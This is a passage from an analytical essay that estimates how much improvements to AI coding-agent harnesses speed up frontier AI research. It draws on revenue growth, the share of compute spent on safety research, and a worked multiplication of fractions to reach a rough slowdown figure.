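Which row of the table applies depends on the tooling in question. Without any tools, Claude could only offer suggestions in a chat window, and most of its contribution would probably disappear, which suggests the bottom half of the table. But every AI company already has agents that run code, so a developer today is only deciding whether to improve them. The second row is a better guess for the effect of a year of ordinary harness improvements, and a single improvement would matter much less.

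A company could measure this directly by randomly giving some research teams the latest harness and others a year-old one, both with the same model, and comparing what they achieve. This would avoid the problem that stopped METR's trial, since nobody would have to work without AI.

The months saved would also do less harm if safety research sped up just as much. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% in research carried out by AI. Anthropic called these figures conservative because work that helped safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. Even in the AI-run research, the great majority of compute still went into making models more capable.

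### What the revenue pays for

Revenue from coding agents could also help a company build its next model sooner. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a more capable model earns more money, which the company can spend on chips for training or experiments, more agents working on research, or better data.

AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown much faster. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd attributed the apparent acceleration in total frontier AI revenue to Anthropic, but thought its growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. These totals include chatbots and every other use of the models, so they don't show how much revenue comes from coding agents. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still covers most of the companies' spending, so revenue is also a poor guide to who pays for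 training.

The share of a company's computing power that depends on better tooling is the product of three fractions: how much of its revenue comes from coding agents, how much of its computing power revenue pays for, and how much of the agents' revenue it would lose with a poorer harness. No published figure settles the third. As an illustration, 40%, 50% and 25% would give

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 5%.

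By Greenblatt's formula, which raises computing power to the power of 0.45, losing that 5% would slow progress by about 2%.

This estimate could be too low, because investors pay for what they expect a company to earn later, and an agent that impresses them might help the company raise several times the agent's revenue. It could also be too high, because a customer who disliked Claude Code could run Claude in Cursor or in a free harness such as OpenCode, and Anthropic would still get paid for the tokens. Much of Anthropic's revenue from Claude Code is therefore due to the model, although the industry as a whole couldn't sell coding agents without some harness.

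METR found that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which suggests that revenue from agents was not the main cause of the recent acceleration. That revenue may still have been needed to keep compute growing at the old rate. The total supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company that wants to keep up needs far more money each year.
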